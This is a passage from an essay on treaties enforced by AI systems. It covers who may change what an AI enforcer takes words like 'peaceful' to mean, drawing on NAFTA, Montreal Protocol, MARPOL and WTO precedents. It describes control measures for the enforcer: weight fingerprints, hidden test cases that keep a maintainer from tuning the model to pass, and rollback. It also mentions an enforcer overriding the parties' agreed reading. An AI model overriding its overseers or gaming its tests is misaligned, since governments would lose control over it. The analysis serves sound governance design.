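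A general rule against abuse could catch tricks that the annex doesn't cover. The United Nations model tax treaty denies benefits where obtaining them was a main purpose of an arrangement and granting them would defeat the treaty's purpose. The test is whether a reasonable taxpayer would have done the same thing without the tax advantage. An AI enforcer would find that much harder to judge than a count of operations, so people should probably apply the rule.

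In the next case, a laboratory wants to spend 4 × 10^26 operations on a new training method in which a finished model only builds up notes during practice sessions. The method isn't on the list, so the enforcer can't decide for itself that this is "training", no matter how many engineers now use the word that way. The run waits 90 days and goes ahead if the parties haven't agreed by then, so a state that likes the method only has to block a decision. If the treaty instead kept the run on hold until they agreed, any rival could stop a new method by blocking the decision. The default rule therefore determines who benefits from a deadlock. A temporary pause is a reasonable compromise because it doesn't permanently forbid something that no state agreed to give up.

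Finally, a military laboratory claims the exception for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Its model would design vaccines for soldiers by predicting which mutations let a virus escape existing ones. This is research by the manual's definition, so the dispute is over whether it is "peaceful". The run falls between the bounds, and the word's meaning at signing applies. If "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive" then, the laboratory doesn't lose merely because people now use it to mean "non-military". But the run resembles both the permitted army vaccine and the forbidden work on a more contagious virus. The labels rule out some arguments but don't decide the case, so a person would still have to judge how much the predictions would help someone design a weapon.

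### Do labels only move the dispute?

A sceptic could object that states will argue about the labels instead of the terms. The laboratory with the new method might say that its practice sessions involve no "operations" of the kind the parties recorded. The question would then be about a fixed term, and the laboratory would avoid the 90-day wait. Tax law supports the objection. In the lawsuit over Canada's treaty with West Germany, the parties argued about which year's law the treaty's rule for undefined terms referred to. The OECD settled the year in 1995, but lawyers can still argue about when "the context otherwise requires". Countries can also disagree about whether a tax treaty covers a matter at all. In its latest update, the OECD (2025) added a paragraph confirming the tax authorities' role in deciding that question for certain disputes.

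The objection is correct that labels can't end interpretation, since words such as "disease" and "weapons" need interpreting too, but labels usually make disputes narrower. In the dispute over the practice sessions, states only have to decide whether the sessions belong on a list, and the treaty provides a procedure and a deadline for that. Without labels, they could argue about old dictionaries, later practice and the treaty's purpose all at once.

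The last row of the table limits the dispute further by covering every word the negotiators forgot to label. Article 3(2) does the same in tax treaties. Without such a row, the presumption from the San Juan case might let an unlabelled generic term evolve if the treaty were permanent. A state could also argue that the parties must have meant the unlabelled words to change, since they fixed others.

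Labels help least when governments use a vague word because they disagree. If one wants "peaceful" to evolve and another wants it fixed, having to label the word will expose the disagreement, and they may not sign. That is a real loss if the vague treaty would have been better than none. The loss is smaller when machines will enforce the word from the first day, because the governments would soon discover anyway that they had agreed to different things.

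## Who should decide when the meaning an AI enforces may change?

A treaty that leaves the meaning of "training" to a later decision must name who makes that decision. The parties could decide unanimously or by a large majority, or they could leave it to a standing body or a court. The AI enforcer and whoever maintains its model could also change how the term is interpreted, whether or not the treaty allows it.

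### When all the parties sign a note

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994, let foreign investors sue a government before arbitrators. It required each government to treat foreign investments "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". The three countries' trade ministers, sitting as the Free Trade Commission, could issue interpretations that bound the arbitrators.

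Pope & Talbot, an American timber company, sued Canada in a dispute over lumber exports. The responsible Canadian officials then stopped cooperating with the company, made burdensome demands for documents, threatened its export quota and misled their own minister. In April 2001 the arbitrators held that Canada had denied the company fair and equitable treatment, which they read as a duty beyond what international law required. They had not yet set the damages when the NAFTA ministers signed the Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001) on 31 July. Under the note, fair and equitable treatment required nothing beyond the minimum that customary international law already guaranteed to foreigners.

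Canada was now both the losing defendant and a co-author of the rule for its own case. The arbitrators in the NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2002) asked whether this made Canada a judge in its own cause. Canada replied that they had no power to question anything the ministers called an interpretation. The arbitrators thought they had a duty to check whether the ministers' note was an interpretation or an amendment, because NAFTA had a separate procedure for amendments, which needed approval under each country's own law. Canada's lawyer had reported finding no negotiating records, but in April 2002 Canada handed over about 1,500 pages containing more than forty drafts. None of the drafts had the word "customary" before "international law". The arbitrators wrote that if they had to choose, they would call the note an amendment.

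They avoided the choice by accepting the note as binding even on their earlier finding, then ruling that the officials had behaved badly enough to breach even the strict standard Canada proposed. Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* summary lists an award of US$527,000 on a claim of US$500 million. The argument continued, and four years after the note, Brower complained in *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment* that few people on either side had supported their conclusions with detailed analysis.

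Joint interpretation was fast because the ministers' interpretation needed no ratification. It also let a defendant help rewrite the rule during its own case. Any of the ministers could have blocked the note, but all three governments could be sued, and the investors had no vote.

The ministers' note didn't settle whether the new standard could change. Canada argued that the customary minimum had not changed since a 1926 decision. The NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal replied that custom evolves with what states do, citing more than 1,800 investment treaties. The ministers had narrowed their clause by tying it to custom, which could widen again. Parties that agree on a new reading of "peaceful" should therefore also agree on whether that reading can change.

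### Can the parties read their treaty however they like?

Lawyers long assumed that the parties to a treaty can settle its meaning by joint agreement. Zarbiyev (2024), in *Are Joint Interpretive Agreements Conclusive?*, quotes James Crawford's view that the parties "own the treaty and can interpret it", perhaps within reason, though nobody else may question their judgment of what is reasonable. In 2018, however, the International Law Commission concluded that such agreements "are not necessarily legally binding". The Vienna Convention requires an interpreter only to take them into account.

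Zarbiyev thinks the Commission misread its own work from the 1960s and ignored distinguished scholars who disagreed. As recently as 2011, the Commission had written that an interpretation agreed by the parties prevails. But Zarbiyev also finds little formal basis for that earlier view, and notes that the International Court of Justice has never called a joint interpretation conclusive. In Zarbiyev's account, the parties had authority because most treaties were bargains between two states and hardly anyone else was in a position to interpret them. Courts and campaign groups now offer rival readings, and many treaties protect individuals or investors, who can lose rights when governments agree on an interpretation among themselves.

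By that reasoning, the parties to the specimen clause should keep nearly all of their old authority, because the clause is a bargain between states and gives companies no rights. They could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating in the treaty, as NAFTA's drafters did, that their joint interpretations bind whoever applies it. The more important limit is domestic, because ministers who can call any change an interpretation can bypass the parliaments that approved the treaty.

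Somebody should therefore be able to ask whether a joint reading is really an amendment, but not the AI enforcer. An enforcer that could reject a reading signed by all forty governments would have final authority over the people it works for. A court could hear the objection while the enforcer kept applying the last undisputed reading.

### Voting when not everyone agrees

Requiring unanimity lets any one party keep an outdated rule in force. The 1987 *Montreal Protocol*, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoids this problem for the numbers in its schedules. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try for consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months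 after the official notice. One set of adjustments, adopted on 7 December 1995, came into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

The two-thirds majority originally also had to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users a collective veto. An amendment published by the UN Environment Programme replaced that requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the states that train the most advanced models and a majority of the others. But if only two states belonged to the first group, a majority would need both, so each would have a veto.

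Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Under MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to an annex. The change counts as accepted after a set period of at least ten months, unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties with half the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later, except for parties that have declared that they don't accept it. A new rule therefore takes at least sixteen months, but dozens of parliaments don't have to approve it first.

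Tacit acceptance helps only after a vote, and governments can fail to hold one. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which administers MARPOL, approved a draft framework that would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption that October. Governments didn't vote in December 2026 either, although World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to only a handful of countries and finds that most backed the core design. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained the delay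 by saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to implement later. Governments will now negotiate a new text that would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned.

Some delegations also argued that mandatory payments fall outside the relevant MARPOL annex, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports. This resembles the dispute over the NAFTA note. When a treaty has a fast procedure and a slow one, opponents of a change will say it requires the slow one.

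An opt-out protects objectors when a change makes a rule stricter, but not when it makes the rule looser. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling. Norway objected in time, so the ban never bound it, and it later resumed commercial hunting. Suppose instead that 39 of 40 parties adopt a wider reading of "peaceful", which permits more activities, and the last party opts out. Its own laboratories remain restricted, while its rivals may now do things it never agreed to allow. By default, treaty law protects the objector in this case. As *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020) explains, a second treaty between A and B doesn't change what they owe C under the first. So an AI treaty could let a majority adopt narrower readings, with a right to opt out, but should require every party's consent to wider ones unless the parties have clearly accepted majority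 rule in advance.

### A standing body or a court

Governments meet rarely, so a smaller body can act sooner. A small council like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is well suited to changing a number in an emergency. Letting such a council redefine a word like "peaceful" is dangerous, because a state would need to win over only a few officials.

A court moves more slowly because it has to wait for a dispute, but once it has ruled, the losing party can't veto the result. Rebecca Crootof wrote about treaties and new technologies in *Jurisprudential space junk*. *Treaty-Following AI* quotes Crootof's argument that treaty drafters can add "reasoned flexibility" without losing cohesion if they designate an authority to resolve disputes over the text in light of later developments. Without such an authority, each government might answer a question about a new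 technology differently.

Maas and Olasunkanmi like the idea of a tribunal guiding how AI agents read a treaty because it ties the agents' readings to a human source. But they worry that the tribunal could move too far from what the parties intended, or have come to intend, and change every agent's behaviour as a result. States might then leave and negotiate a new treaty. On the other hand, a tribunal that can revise its interpretation keeps agents from being locked in to a text written at one moment. They don't say whether this benefit outweighs the risk.

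Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the World Trade Organization's founding agreement reserved interpretation to a body of government representatives, yet its panels and Appellate Body came to do much of the interpreting. The United States objected to what it saw as overreach and blocked new appointments, and by the end of 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals. This history suggests that a power to overrule judges is of little use to governments that can't agree to use it, and agreement is hard because the country that won a case will usually like the ruling and can help block its reversal.

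Lamp's *Arrested norm development* describes how the European Economic Community saw this difficulty under the older trade rules. The Community argued that letting a party block a ruling against it made that party "both judge and jury in its own case". But if no party could block the legal interpretation behind the ruling, a party might acquire obligations it had never accepted. The Community therefore distinguished between settling a dispute and giving the treaty an authoritative meaning.

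That distinction suits an AI treaty well. A tribunal could decide whether one laboratory may train its vaccine model, and its reasoning could guide similar cases for, say, two years. After that, the tribunal's interpretation would lapse unless the parties confirmed it. The treaty would be applied somewhat less consistently, and a party that disliked a sensible ruling could wait for it to expire. Still, drift by a tribunal is the more urgent danger when one ruling can change the behaviour of every agent within hours. Lock-in usually takes longer to do harm, and an end date or a scheduled review can limit it.

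### The authority that no treaty grants

Even if a treaty gives an AI enforcer no power to change a meaning, the enforcer may do so whenever it meets an unfamiliar case, influenced by whoever made the request or supplied the documents. Each government might also want its own agents to favor its interests. Maas and Olasunkanmi compare such agents to a foreign ministry's lawyers, who look for a defensible reading that suits their employer, while a neutral judge would look for the best one. They think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests entirely, so the same sentence could end up with a slightly different meaning for each government.

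The company that maintains the model has even more power, because it can change thousands of future decisions in an evening by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or replacing it. It may only want to cut costs or fix a security fault, and may not notice that the model now applies "peaceful" to fewer activities. The company's home government could also order a change or quietly ask for one. If most parties rely on models from one or two countries, those countries could change the treaty in practice without proposing an amendment.

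| Who decides | Who can start a change | Who can block it | How fast | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parties | Any party | Any party | At once if all agree, otherwise never | A party that gains from delay, or all the governments at outsiders' expense |
| Large majority | Any party | A minority of about a third, or one group | Often a year or more | A bloc, or a power that can press smaller states |
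| Standing body | Its members or staff | Enough of its members | Days or weeks | Whoever funds it or picks its members |
| Court | A party with a dispute | Nobody, once it rules | Often years | Whoever chooses the judges |
| AI enforcer | Anyone who sends requests or documents | Nobody | Immediately | Anyone who can shape its evidence |
| Maintainer | The company or its government | Nobody outside, by default | Hours | Its owner or its government |

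The last two rows give the strongest reason to separate the power to install a reading from the power to choose it. The parties should choose what vague words mean, using a majority procedure to set numbers and a tribunal to settle individual disputes. The enforcer could report cases it finds hard. The maintainer would build what the parties chose, and other people would check the result.

### Controls on a new version

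No treaty has yet controlled an AI model in this way, so the following safeguards are inferences from older procedures and from what is technically plausible.

The first is joint approval of every version. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest checking that the weights (the model's internal numbers) in a data centre match those of an approved model, and locking certified models against changes. Inspectors could check the weights with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code. The fingerprint should also cover the standing instructions, the software tools and the archive of treaty documents, since these also affect how the model reads the treaty. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the package, but not that the package reads the treaty correctly or that no ministry is running another model elsewhere.

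*Treaty-Following AI* also raises the possibility of connecting every agent to a certified server, which could randomly check the agents' legal judgments against those of an independent AI. This might catch changes that fingerprints miss. But the server's operator could then influence every party's agents at once, so the parties would need to control updates to the server just as strictly.

Before approving a new version of the model, the parties should see the cases that it decides differently from the old one. An overall score would hide too much, because the few differences might all concern the one subject a government cares about, such as military vaccines. Laboratories could remove secret details from the cases before publication. Testers should keep some cases hidden from the maintainer, who could otherwise tune the model to pass.

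Governments and laboratories also need notice of changes, perhaps as much as the Montreal Protocol gives. Urgent security repairs can't wait that long, so the treaty could allow a repair immediately if it changed no outcome in the tests, but end it after thirty days unless it is approved.

A new reading shouldn't lead to penalties for earlier conduct. Canada argued that the NAFTA note merely stated what the clause had always meant, and the NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal read the words "shall be binding" as covering even its own earlier finding. An AI treaty should specify that a reading applies only to requests filed after it takes effect. That would also stop a government from changing the rule to help a request already under review. A training run that is halfway through when the meaning narrows is a harder case. Letting it finish is fairer to the laboratory, but the parties might reasonably reserve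 the power to stop a run that proved dangerous.

Finally, the parties need a way to restore the last approved reading. This requires a working copy of the old version, held by someone other than the maintainer, and computers that can still run it. If any party could restore the old version for any reason, each would have a veto over every update. A better rule would require proof that the new version had decided a real case differently from the old one in a way the published list hadn't disclosed.

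### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose forty states have joined a treaty containing the specimen clause. Under that clause, the meaning of "peaceful" can change only within the bounds it sets and only if all the parties agree. The treaty also counts silence for six months after formal notice as agreement.

On 1 March 2032 one government proposes that "peaceful scientific purposes" should include predicting which mutations let a virus escape existing vaccines, even in a military laboratory. Enforcers have been refusing such runs. A legal panel checks whether the proposal would allow weapons design. That would be outside the bounds and would make the proposal an amendment. The panel narrowly decides that it wouldn't allow weapons design.

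The maintainer builds a candidate version but can't install it. Testers from several countries run it and the current version on 5,000 cases, made up of the agreed examples and past requests. The two versions give different results on 46. In 40 of these, the candidate allows a vaccine run that the current version refuses, which is the intended change. In four, it allows research on mutations that don't occur in nature, and in two it refuses civilian projects that have nothing to do with viruses. The secretariat sends all 46 cases to every government in May.

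On 10 August one party objects in writing. It accepts the forty vaccine runs but fears that the other four could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The other 39 parties are content with the proposal, but it fails. The enforcers keep the approved version, so nothing changes for any laboratory.

A different procedure would have given a different result. With a Montreal-style vote of 39 to 1, the reading would have bound the objector too, unless its group had only two states. Under tacit acceptance, one objection in forty would have been far too few to stop the reading. The objector could have opted out only for its own laboratories, which would not have affected the research it feared. A tribunal would have treated its objection as one argument among others. The veto was useful here because the objector had found a real fault, but it would also have let a government block the reading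 out of spite or to get a favour in return.

The proposer tries again on 1 October with a version that is limited to mutations already found in nature and requires the results to be shared with all the parties. This time 38 outcomes change, all of them vaccine runs. The earlier objector agrees in writing and nobody else objects by 1 April 2033, so the parties adopt the reading. It takes effect six months later, on 1 October, after inspectors have matched the fingerprint in each data centre. Laboratories that were refused can apply again, and nobody faces a penalty for a run under the old reading.

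In November an enforcer approves a run on an artificial mutation, which the old version would have refused. None of the 38 cases was of this kind. The objecting party invokes the return clause, and within a day every enforcer is back on the old version while the testers look for the cause. But the laboratory finished its run the week before and already has the model.
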